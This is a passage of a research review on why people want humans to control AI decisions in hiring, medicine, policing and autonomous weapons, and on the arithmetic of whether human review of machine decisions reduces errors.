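Among the job seekers, a human decision had a slightly larger effect on women's choices (0.289) than on men's (0.253), and previous experience of being evaluated by AI made no significant difference. Wang and colleagues did not correlate people's preference for a human with their sensitivity to errors, but the data are public, so other researchers could.

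### Why people pay for control

People may want a human to decide because a human can catch mistakes, because they want someone to hold responsible, or because they value control for its own sake. Some also object to machines making certain decisions at all, especially the decision to kill. The reason matters to a designer because only the wish to catch mistakes should fade as the machine improves.

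#### Catching mistakes

The Australians who designed a submarine and a drone mostly justified human control as a way to prevent mistakes or hold someone accountable. The hiring study tested the first reason more directly. If applicants want an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes. Suppose applicants expect appeals to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. Appeals would then save 5 qualified applicants in 100 when the error rate is 10%, and 15 when it is 30%. At 0.014 per percentage point, the effect of an appeal on applicants' choices should grow by about 0.14.

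Wang and colleagues decided in advance to treat any change smaller than 0.05 in either direction as negligible. They then ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole margin of error falls within that range. This is a stricter standard than failing to find a difference, since a small or noisy study can miss one that exists. The changes for the appeal (+0.001), the opt-out (+0.005), the explanation (+0.010) and the bias audit (+0.012) all passed the test.

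The effect of human involvement was 0.285 at an error rate of 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. The change from 10% to 30% was −0.046, with a margin of error from −0.067 to −0.025, so people may have valued human involvement less as errors became more common. We would expect the opposite if they wanted a human there to catch mistakes.

The fall may only reflect how the researchers measured it. At an error rate of 30%, few applicants chose either kind of system, which left less room for a gap between them. Odds are less sensitive to this. The odds of choosing a system with a human (74 to 26) were 3.4 times the odds of choosing the AI alone (45 to 55) at a 10% error rate, and still 3.1 times as high at 30%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a model based on odds, the change was no longer statistically significant, and they draw no conclusion from it. Applicants showed no sign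 in either analysis of wanting a human more when the machine was worse.

A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. Applicants slightly preferred an AI that makes suggestions to one that screens applications first. A human sees the applications the AI would reject only when the AI makes suggestions. If applicants wanted a human to catch mistaken rejections, their preference should have grown with the error rate, but it did not.

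These results do not rule out that applicants wanted a human to catch mistakes. Applicants may have thought that a company whose system makes many errors would also handle appeals badly, which would cancel out the greater need for appeals. They may also have assumed that the error rate already included human corrections, in which case a human could not improve accuracy further. Even the best system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so the study can't show whether people would still want a human if mistakes were very rare.

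Bansak and Paulson's results suggest that beliefs about accuracy matter. Their respondents could see each decision-maker's performance, yet still tended to choose the type they believed did better in reality. Some may not have trusted the numbers. A person who suspects that an algorithm makes more errors than reported has a practical reason to prefer a human, and a conjoint experiment will record this preference as a willingness to accept more errors.

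#### Someone to hold responsible

The Danish result is the strongest evidence that people want someone to answer for a decision. But the survey offered only a choice between a responsible physician and a responsible system. A system can't apologise, pay compensation or lose its licence, so many respondents may have understood the second option as "nobody is responsible". They might have been equally satisfied if the hospital or the manufacturer were liable. They may also have assumed that a responsible physician would check the decision carefully, and so valued responsibility partly as another way to catch mistakes.

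In the hiring study, the bias audit had the smallest effect of all the features. An audit makes a company answerable for its overall results but gives a rejected applicant nobody to turn to. The small effect fits the idea that people want someone to answer for their own case, though it could also be because the audit addressed only bias and not errors in general.

#### Control for its own sake

Some people want control even when it can hardly improve the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants predicted how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, with a cash bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. While 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast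 by up to 10 percentiles.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust it by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust it by 10, even though a 2-percentile adjustment can't do much to reduce an average error of 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control, but not necessarily more of it. People who could adjust the model also used it more often, made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses.

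Yet this does not prove that participants valued control in itself. Those who rejected the unchangeable model may have thought, wrongly, that they could forecast better than it could. Others may have overestimated how much a small correction would help. An experiment has to remove such beliefs to isolate the value of control.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a way to measure how much people value the right to decide. A participant could keep the right to make a decision or hand it to a partner, and the experimenters found the point at which the participant was indifferent between the two. They later offered the participant the payoffs and probabilities of each option as plain lotteries, with nothing left to decide. Suppose the participant now values the lottery from handing over the decision at $11 and the lottery from keeping it at $10.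 Since the participant had been indifferent between the two options, the right to decide must have been worth $1 by itself. Bartling and colleagues found that most participants valued the right beyond what it earned them.

People also dislike losing control to a machine that works alongside them. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a game in which a person and an AI agent collected moving targets for a joint score. One agent ignored the human's actions and often took targets the human was already pursuing. It collected more points than any other agent, but players chose it in only 20% of comparisons when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful. Another agent used the same planning method but avoided the target the human had picked, and players chose it in 65% and 62% of comparisons, respectively.

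Teams with the considerate agent scored slightly less than teams with the selfish agent when targets were scarce, and about the same when targets were plentiful. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and when targets were scarce they also avoided agents that took their targets. Neither the human's score nor the agent's score predicted which agent people preferred. Mayer and colleagues interpret these preferences as a wish to contribute meaningfully. Players received the same $5 whatever they scored, so the experiment doesn't show how much money or accuracy they would have given up for a more considerate partner.

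In all three of these studies, the people who wanted control would exercise it themselves, whereas a human decision about a job applicant or a patient gives control to a manager or a doctor. The appeal and the opt-out come closest to giving applicants control of their own. Their effects add up to 0.156 + 0.129 = 0.285, about the same as the effect of a human decision. If the two effects are additive, an AI that decides alone but lets applicants demand a human before or after the decision would be about as popular as a human who decides without applicants having either right.

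Wang and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a fair procedure shows people respect. They cite experiments in which people judged a decision fairer if they had been able to speak, even too late to change it. This could explain why the value of an appeal did not depend on the error rate, but the hiring study did not measure whether applicants felt respected.

#### Separating the reasons

People may want a human to decide because they want to catch mistakes, hold someone responsible or have a say. These motives lead to different predictions, which a future conjoint experiment could test by varying three features independently.

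| Why people want a human | A machine that almost never errs | A named person who answers for the decision but doesn't make it | An appeal that rarely changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch mistakes | Would satisfy them | Would help little | Would help little |
| To hold someone responsible | Would not satisfy them | Would satisfy them | Would help if someone must justify the decision |
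| To have a say | Would not satisfy them | Would help little | Would satisfy them |

The survey would have to state that the error rate already accounts for any corrections by humans, and it would have to include rates well below 10%. It should also ask respondents afterwards whether they believed the figures. People who doubt that the machine almost never errs would keep asking for a human, and without this question the researcher could mistake their doubt for a wish to have a say.

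## How preferences change with the stakes and over time

People who want human control over one system may not want it over another, or over the same system a few years later. Surveys on weapons give the clearest evidence, because researchers compared machines that kill with machines that don't, and told some respondents that the machine makes fewer mistakes than a person. People care most about human control when the machine can kill, but even then many choose the machine when told it is safer.

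### What carries over from one system to another

The American job seekers would accept a wrongful rejection rate up to 19 percentage points higher to have a human make the decision. A figure like this applies to a different system only if people trade control for accuracy at the same rate there. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Minehunter | Armed drone | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-worth of a human who can intervene | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
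| Part-worth of one percentage point fewer errors | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Extra errors people would accept to keep the human | 8 points | 8 points | 4 points |

People want human control twice as strongly for the drone as for the minehunter, but they also care twice as much about errors, so they would accept the same number of extra errors to have a human in control. They want human control equally strongly for the taxi and the minehunter, but would accept only half as many extra errors for the taxi. Comparing only how strongly people want human control would wrongly suggest that they would accept more extra errors for the drone than for the minehunter, and the same number for the taxi as for the minehunter.

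To test whether the exchange rate carries over, the researcher randomly assigns a system to each respondent and keeps the wording, the features and the range of error rates the same. For the minehunter and the drone, the model is

*V* = *a* × (human) + *b* × (accuracy) + drone × [*c* × (human) + *d* × (accuracy)]

where "drone" is 1 for the drone and 0 for the minehunter. The exchange rate is *a* / *b* for the minehunter and (*a* + *c*) / (*b* + *d*) for the drone. If the two ratios differ by more than chance would explain, the result does not carry over. The Australian submarine and drone tasks can't provide this test, because their formats differed as well as their machines.

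### Six military uses in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. It asked them how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three uses involve lethal force and three do not, and within each set the AI takes over more of the decision with each successive use. The last column of the table shows the average for the eight democracies, which are all the countries surveyed except China.

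| Use of AI | UK | Germany | US | Taiwan | Eight democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Not lethal* | | | | | |
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.40 | 5.24 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.33 | 5.12 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.36 | 5.05 |
| *Lethal* | | | | | |
| Identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.38 | 5.01 |
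| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.28 | 4.87 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 5.06 | 4.45 |

Moving from AI that advises a person to AI that acts alone lowered the average rating by 0.07 points for the non-lethal uses and by 0.42 for the lethal ones. Even so, only the British average for the fully autonomous weapon fell below 4, the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, which is wrong for a scale from 1 to 7.)

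People can disagree deeply even when their average rating is near the middle. American ratings of the autonomous weapon had a standard deviation of 1.97, close to the 2.0 that would result if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven answers. About 22% of Americans and 33% of the French had no opinion and did not rate this weapon.

Differences between countries explained only about 5% of the variation in overall support, so a survey of one country gives a fair idea of how much support to expect in another. It predicts less reliably how much people care about human control. Support for AI that carries out attacks was lower than for AI that suggests them by 0.65 points in Germany but only 0.22 in Taiwan.

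Each use is also a different task, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of human control. The autonomous weapon is described as a "defense system", which probably sounds more acceptable than a weapon that searches for people to attack. None of the six descriptions includes how well the AI performs.

### What predicts support

Belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support. A person one standard deviation above average in this belief rated the six uses about 0.63 points higher. People who were more willing to use military force were also more supportive.

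Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition with three statements, such as that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Agreement averaged 6.07 out of 7 in the eight democracies, but it hardly predicted support for military AI in general. It mainly predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon. People one standard deviation above average in principled opposition rated that weapon 0.17 points lower, while people one standard deviation above average in belief in AI's benefits rated it 0.74 points higher. Many people apparently endorse the principle and still find a particular autonomous weapon acceptable.

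Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, as were people with more confidence in international rules. They suggest that someone who thinks AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it because the enemy will. The results could also come from a habit of choosing high numbers, which meant agreement or approval on nearly every question. Such a habit would hide part of any conflict between principled opposition and support, and it might explain why people with stronger principled objections rated the non-lethal uses slightly higher than others did. The survey company removed 1,388 people who answered too fast or gave suspiciously uniform answers, but that catches only the extreme cases.

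### Telling people that the machine makes fewer mistakes

In early polls, most people opposed autonomous weapons, but the questions didn't include information about how well the weapons performed. In 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz tested whether such information affected support. Some Americans read that autonomous weapons were more effective than other weapons, or would protect American troops, while others read that they were no more effective. Support was higher when the weapons seemed more necessary.

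No group in Horowitz's experiment read that autonomous weapons performed worse than other weapons. Horowitz said this was because an earlier survey by Charli Carpenter had already shown that Americans opposed such weapons by default, so the open question was whether anything would reduce that opposition. Carpenter replied that the experiment made people think only about short-term military need and ignore harm to civilians and the gradual dehumanisation of war.

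A later experiment measured performance by harm to civilians. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to imagine a United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could strike a suspected training camp in a village with a drone controlled remotely by a human pilot or with one that chose its own target. Respondents read randomly assigned information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, then said which drone they preferred. The paper reports the 7% in the table directly, and the other shares are approximations based on its odds ratios.

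| Risk of misidentifying civilians | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher with the human pilot | about 61% |
| Much higher with the human pilot | about 66% |

Some of the initial aversion came from beliefs about accuracy. Another 300 Americans guessed that the risk was about 55% for the autonomous drone and about 37% for the piloted one. But correcting this belief did not remove the aversion, as about 87% still preferred the human pilot when the risks were equal.

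The public seems to fall into roughly three groups. About 13% accept the autonomous drone when it is as safe as the piloted one. Almost half prefer the piloted drone when the risks are equal but switch when the autonomous one is somewhat safer. About a third prefer a human pilot even when that means a much higher risk to civilians.

Making the autonomous drone much safer instead of somewhat safer seems to have won over few people, and the difference was not statistically significant. But with only about 200 people in each group, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the real gain could be as large as 15 points.

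Job seekers were harder to persuade than people in the drone experiment, and tended to prefer a human even when the AI made somewhat fewer mistakes. One possible reason is that the drone experiment gave people a single number to compare, while the hiring systems also differed in appeals, explanations and audits. Another is that the job seekers were choosing who would judge them.

Most of this evidence is American. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It varied the information people read about the risk of misidentifying targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's announcement, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type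 of enemy made no significant difference. This removes one doubt about the earlier American result, that people might accept an autonomous weapon only against terrorists. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries, as it was in the nine-country survey. The announcement does not give the size of the effects, so it is unclear whether a modest safety advantage would win majority support outside the United States.

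### Who stays opposed

According to Jungherr and colleagues' summary, Horowitz and Sarah Maxey (2026) distinguish two kinds of opposition to autonomous weapons. Some people think it is wrong to remove humans from life-and-death decisions, while other people's opposition depends on how well the weapons work. Estimates of the share whose opposition does not depend on performance range from 8% to 41% of the public, depending on how researchers measure it.

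| Measure | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| Australians who opposed autonomous targeting even if it did better than humans | 8% |
| Americans who preferred a human pilot despite a much higher risk to civilians | about 34% |
| People in 28 countries who opposed autonomous weapons and said they would cross a moral line | about 41% |

The last figure comes from a December 2020 poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded. Human Rights Watch's *killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62% of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons, 21% supported them and 17% were unsure. About 66% of the opponents, or 41% of all respondents, said that such weapons would cross a moral line.

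Opponents in the poll could give more than one reason, and about 53% of them said that the weapons would be unaccountable. Those who chose "moral line" may still accept a weapon that spares more civilians. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found signs of this when they questioned their participants again a month later. People who cared more about human dignity were more likely to prefer the human pilot, but many of them seemed willing to set this concern aside when the autonomous drone was even modestly safer.

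The 34% is probably also too high. Some of these people may not have believed the risk figures, and others may have expected a pilot to notice something the figures did not cover. The Australian 8% may be too low, because it is easy to accept a weapon that "does better than humans" when nobody has said what it does better. The American experiment also did not let people reject both drones, so its results don't show whether someone insists on a human pilot or opposes the strike.

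Researchers could measure support for human control better by asking each person several times to choose a human-controlled weapon, an autonomous weapon or neither, while lowering the autonomous weapon's stated error rate towards zero. Only people who believed these rates and chose the human-controlled weapon every time would count as unconditional supporters of human control.

Accountability mattered less in this experiment than one would expect from the Danish hospital survey, where responsibility outweighed everything else. Most Americans in a separate sample of 1,037 thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable (57%) or morally responsible (55%) if an autonomous drone killed civilians. But people who thought so were no more likely to prefer the human pilot. Telling respondents that military officers would answer for unlawful deaths also made no significant difference.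 The Danes had to choose between a responsible doctor and a responsible machine, whereas a human commander ordered the strike with either drone, so many respondents may have assumed that the commander was responsible in both cases.

### Cars, surgery, policing and drones

Comparing several uses in a single experiment avoids some of the problems of comparing separate surveys. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) asked 1,008 Americans in October 2022 to rate AI systems for cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. Each system was fully autonomous, manually controlled, or switchable between human and machine control, and was correct 85%, 90% or 99% of the time. The table shows how much each feature changed support, measured on a scale from 1 to 5.

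| Feature | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous instead of manual | −0.13 |
| Switch between human and machine instead of manual | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Correct 90% of the time instead of 85% | +0.12 |
| Correct 99% of the time instead of 85% | +0.39 |

On these figures, higher accuracy more than made up for the loss of control. A fully autonomous car that is right 99% of the time scores 3.52, compared with 3.27 for a manual system that is right 85% of the time. People still preferred human control when accuracy was equal, as a manual system that is right 99% of the time scores 3.65.

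Of the options in the experiment, the switch is the closest to keeping a steering wheel in a self-driving car. It raised support by 0.15 compared with full autonomy, about as much as 5 extra percentage points of accuracy. Kreps and colleagues write in their discussion that people preferred the switch to both full autonomy and full human control, but their estimates support only the preference over full autonomy.

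Manual control is also an ambiguous category. The researchers defined it as having no machine assistance, but respondents still read how often the AI was correct, so some may have imagined a human with excellent software and others a human working alone.

Support for cars, drones, surgery and moderation was about the same, while police surveillance scored 0.15 higher than cars. These support levels don't show whether people value human control equally in all five uses. The −0.13 effect of full autonomy is an average over the five, with a standard error of 0.043. Each use received only a fifth of the ratings, so the standard error would be about 0.043 × √5 = 0.10 for a single use and about 0.14 for the difference between two. If full autonomy had no effect on support for cars but lowered it by 0.25 points for drones, the study could easily have missed the difference. A survey comparing systems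 therefore needs several times as many people as one that studies a single system.

In a second experiment, Kreps and colleagues told people that AI would either enhance or replace human judgment. For social media moderation, support was about 9% higher when AI enhanced human judgment. For drones, support was higher when AI replaced it. The researchers suggest that people may not know that humans still authorise drone strikes, or may be more open to autonomous drones than scholars assume. The experiment had seven groups of roughly 144 people each, so the drone result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

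### Stakes for whom?

One way to compare studies with different error ranges is to divide the value respondents placed on having a human by the value they placed on the full range of performance offered. For example, job seekers valued having a human at 19 points, which is 95% of the 20-point range of error rates in their survey.

| Decision | Whom it affects | Value of the human, as a share of the performance range |
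|---|---|---|
| Job application | The respondent | 95% |
| Diagnosis of a rash | The respondent | 57% |
| The five uses in the "trust paradox" experiment | Mostly other people | 33% |
| Release before trial | Other people | 20% |
| Bank loan | Other people | 10% |

The seriousness of the decision doesn't explain this order, since a wrongful jail term is worse than a missed job interview. Respondents valued the human most where they imagined themselves as the person being judged. This pattern rests on only five comparisons, and the ranges differ in ways that the division can't correct, such as whether the worst system on offer was bad or terrible. Researchers could test the idea directly by asking half of respondents to choose a system for themselves and the other half to choose for strangers.

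If the pattern is real, surveys about weapons may understate how much people would want a human to decide if they lived where the weapons were in use. The nine-country survey did not cover Ukraine or other active war zones. Cars would also be a special case, because passengers put themselves at risk and might take the wheel.

Experience may matter for cars too. *Adopting AI* (2023) compared American opinion in 2018 and 2020 on autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People who were familiar with AI and similar technologies were more likely to support all of these except weapons. Familiarity may make people more comfortable, but people who already like technology are also more likely to learn about it. If familiarity does have this effect, riding in a driverless taxi might make someone more willing to give up the steering wheel, but it probably wouldn't change their view of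 armed drones.

### More demand for human control after ChatGPT

Demand for human control rose in Switzerland as machines got better, which suggests that poor machine performance is not the only reason people want it. Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. They asked how seven kinds of decision should be made, from detecting fake news to releasing prisoners. The table averages the answers over all seven.

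| Who should decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a human | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI, with a human who checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Only AI | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

In 2023, two-thirds still wanted a human and a machine to share the work. The share choosing "only a human" grew mostly because fewer people wanted AI to decide under human supervision. Very few people wanted AI to decide alone in either year.

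Demand for human control was highest for serious decisions such as releasing a prisoner, ending a patient's therapy, hiring and medical diagnosis. In 2023, about 40% of respondents wanted only humans to make these decisions. But demand grew fastest for decisions about money. On a scale from 1 (only AI) to 4 (only a human), the average rose by 0.25 for insurance premiums and 0.26 for loans, compared with about 0.10 for the other five decisions. Demand had started fairly low for insurance and loans, so the gap between serious and routine decisions may have narrowed.

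People with university degrees accepted AI about as much in 2023 as in 2022, while people with less education became more critical of it. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans.

The two waves had different respondents, so they can't show which individuals changed their minds. They also can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, although 96% of respondents in the second wave had heard of it and Swiss news coverage of AI had tripled. The survey included no question about whether people thought AI had become more accurate. Some may have noticed ChatGPT's mistakes and would be reassured by a lower error rate, but others may have worried because it worked so well, and a lower error rate wouldn't reassure them.

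### Did opposition to autonomous weapons grow?

Ipsos polls suggest that opposition to autonomous weapons grew in the late 2010s, from 56% in January 2017 to 61% in 2018 (Amnesty International, 2019). By December 2020 it was 62%. But the polls covered 23, 26 and 28 countries respectively, and opinion differs a great deal between countries. Ipsos's report on the 2018 poll, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries...*, found 37% opposed in India, 41% in Israel and 60% in China. Adding or dropping a few countries can change the overall figure by several points, so a fair comparison would include only the countries polled every time.

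The nine-country survey of 2026 seems to show the opposite. In 2018, 52% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 24% supported them, but in 2026 Americans on average rated an autonomous weapon slightly above the middle of the scale. Opposition may have weakened during the war in Ukraine, where autonomous drones have become important, but the wording of the questions may account for the whole difference. The 2018 question was about weapons that select and attack targets in war, and it contrasted them with drones that humans control. The 2026 question described a defence system that destroys enemy units, and it was asked alongside five milder uses of AI. To find out whether opinion has changed, researchers would have to ask the old question again, or randomly give each respondent one of the two versions.

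The 2026 survey can at least serve as a baseline for measuring how opinion changes after later events. Early that year, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic publicly disagreed over limits Anthropic wanted to place on military uses of its models. Jungherr and colleagues cite a newspaper account of the failed talks from 1 March, one day before their fieldwork ended, so most respondents probably answered before they could have read it. Repeating the six questions would show whether the penalty for removing the human has grown since then. A poll about the dispute itself should ask supporters of such limits whether they want them because the models make too many mistakes or because they think a person should decide to kill, however accurate the models become.

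## Checking whether human control makes a system more reliable

Many people want human control because they expect it to prevent errors. Researchers can test that expectation for any given system, but they have to count both the machine errors a reviewer catches and the correct decisions the reviewer overturns. Experiments have found that, on average, people working with a machine do better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the machine alone, whichever is better.

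### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a machine errs at rate *e*. A reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct decisions. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if *f* is less than *ec* / (1 − *e*).

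Suppose a minehunter misjudges 2% of objects and its operator catches 60% of those errors. Review helps only if the operator wrongly overrides less than 0.012 / 0.98 = 1.2% of the machine's correct decisions. Even an operator who leaves 95% of them alone raises the error rate to 5.7%, because the machine makes 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so the operator has far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

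The result changes if the operator sees only the 10% of objects for which the machine's confidence is lowest, and 80% of its errors are among them. The table applies the same invented figures to 1,000 objects.

| | No review | Review of everything | Review of the least certain 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that remain | 20 | 8 | 10.4 |
| Errors the operator adds | 0 | 49 | 4.2 |
| **Total errors** | **20** | **57** | **14.6** |
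| **Error rate** | **2.0%** | **5.7%** | **1.5%** |

Selective review works here because the software misjudges 16 of the 100 doubtful objects. The operator could wrongly override up to 11% of the correct decisions in this group and still reduce errors overall. But objects that are hard for the software to judge may also be hard for a person. If the operator caught only 40% of the errors in this group and overrode 15% of the correct decisions, the total error rate would be 2.6%, higher than with no review.

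A more accurate machine also leaves fewer errors for an operator to correct. If the machine's error rate is 0.2% and the operator still catches 60% of errors, the operator must wrongly override fewer than about 1 in 800 correct decisions for the review to reduce total errors.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes how to choose which cases people review when staff can review only a limited number. The software decides alone when its estimated probability is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and people review the rest. The designer picks the thresholds that give the most correct decisions without exceeding the number of reviews the staff can handle. If the goal isn't simply the number of correct decisions, the best range to review may not be centred on 50%.

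### When one error is worse than another

Counting errors treats a wrongful strike and a wrongly withheld one as equally bad. Suppose a drone proposes 1,000 strikes, 20 of them wrong, and an operator with the same *c* of 60% and *f* of 5% can veto any of them. The operator prevents 12 wrongful strikes and blocks 49 justified ones. If a wrongful strike is *K* times as bad as a wrongly withheld one, the veto does more good than harm if 12*K* exceeds 49, or *K* is above about 4. Someone who considers it 100 times worse to kill a family by mistake than to let a target escape should want the veto, even though it nearly triples the number of errors. On a ship defending itself against missiles, failing to fire may be the worse error, and in that case the same operator would do more harm than good.

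Review also costs time and money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for single cases that includes this cost. A person should review a case when the machine's chance of being wrong exceeds the error rate after review plus the cost of the review divided by the cost of an error. For example, if reviewers still get 3% of cases wrong, a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, review is worthwhile when the machine has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If an error costs $10,000, the threshold falls to just above 3%, but it can't fall below 3% however costly the error.

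By this rule, the Australian submarine's 99% threshold for asking permission makes sense only if operators are very accurate. When the software rates an object 98.5% likely to be a mine, asking the operator helps only if the operator would be wrong less than 1.5% of the time. These ratings must also be accurate, meaning that 98.5% of the objects rated at 98.5% are mines.

Errors of the same kind can also differ in severity. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked people to rate a simulated AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. The position of the missed people affected the ratings most, although participants knew that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. Their concern with position was reasonable, since missing someone on the rails is worse than missing someone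 on the platform. But their ratings combined the number of misses with the danger of each, so a safety audit should record the two separately.

### Measuring what a reviewer does

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the clinician's final decision. Researchers can then count changes from correct to incorrect as well as from incorrect to correct. This works when the correct answer becomes known later, as it does after a biopsy.

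Measuring how often a reviewer catches errors takes many cases when errors are rare. At a 2% error rate, 1,000 reviewed decisions contain 20 errors. If the reviewer catches 12 of them, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. Researchers can plant extra errors to get a more precise estimate, but reviewers who see errors often may become more alert than they are in normal work.

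In some settings, the decision itself hides the truth. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, solve part of this problem by randomising which cases come with an algorithm's recommendation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges see 1,000 defendants with recommendations and 1,000 without, and release 700 in each group. With recommendations, 100 of those released commit a crime, compared with 130 without. Let *G* be the number in each group who would behave well if released, which randomisation makes about equal. The judges' errors are the well-behaved people they jailed plus the offenders they released:

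- with recommendations, (*G* − 600) + 100 = *G* − 500
- without recommendations, (*G* − 570) + 130 = *G* − 440

*G* is unknown, but subtracting one total from the other cancels it out, so we can still calculate that the recommendations prevented 60 errors. The method gives only a range of possible error rates for the algorithm deciding alone.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method in Dane County, Wisconsin, where an algorithm recommended either release on a signature or cash bail. Its recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Keeping a human in charge did prevent errors in this court. The algorithm alone would have predicted missed court dates and violent crime less accurately than the judge, largely because it would have demanded cash from too many people who posed no risk. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review wider research on such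 tools and find at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated the analysis in October 2026 with studies of generative AI. It used AI agents to find and read the papers, and 420 qualified. Both analyses measure the difference in performance in standard deviations.

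| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The first row is the usual evidence that people and AI make a good team. But someone deciding whether to add a human reviewer to a machine needs a comparison with the machine alone, and only a minority of the newer studies made one. The second row probably exaggerates the loss a little, because the better of two measured results tends to be better partly by chance.

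The averages combine very different results. In the 2024 analysis, people using AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. In the same design with bird photographs, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, human control improves accuracy most where the AI is weakest, and that advantage may disappear as the AI improves.

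In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI advised and a human made the final decision. Dividing the work may be better, because combinations in the 2026 analysis did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. However, the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical experiment in enough detail to calculate *c* and *f*. For each of 16 dermatology questions, 46 physicians gave an answer, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and then kept or changed their own. Across these 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts also show how often the AI was right.

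| Physician's final answer | AI right (644) | AI wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |

The AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians' final answers were less accurate than the AI's. If we treat the physicians as reviewers, they caught 31 of the AI's 92 errors (*c* = 34%) and overrode 67 of its 644 correct answers (*f* = 10.4%). At that *c*, they would have improved on the AI only if *f* had been below 4.8%. These were written questions, however. A doctor who can examine the patient has information the AI lacks and might catch more of its errors.

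*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials of doctors using AI, which had similar results. In one 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but the doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

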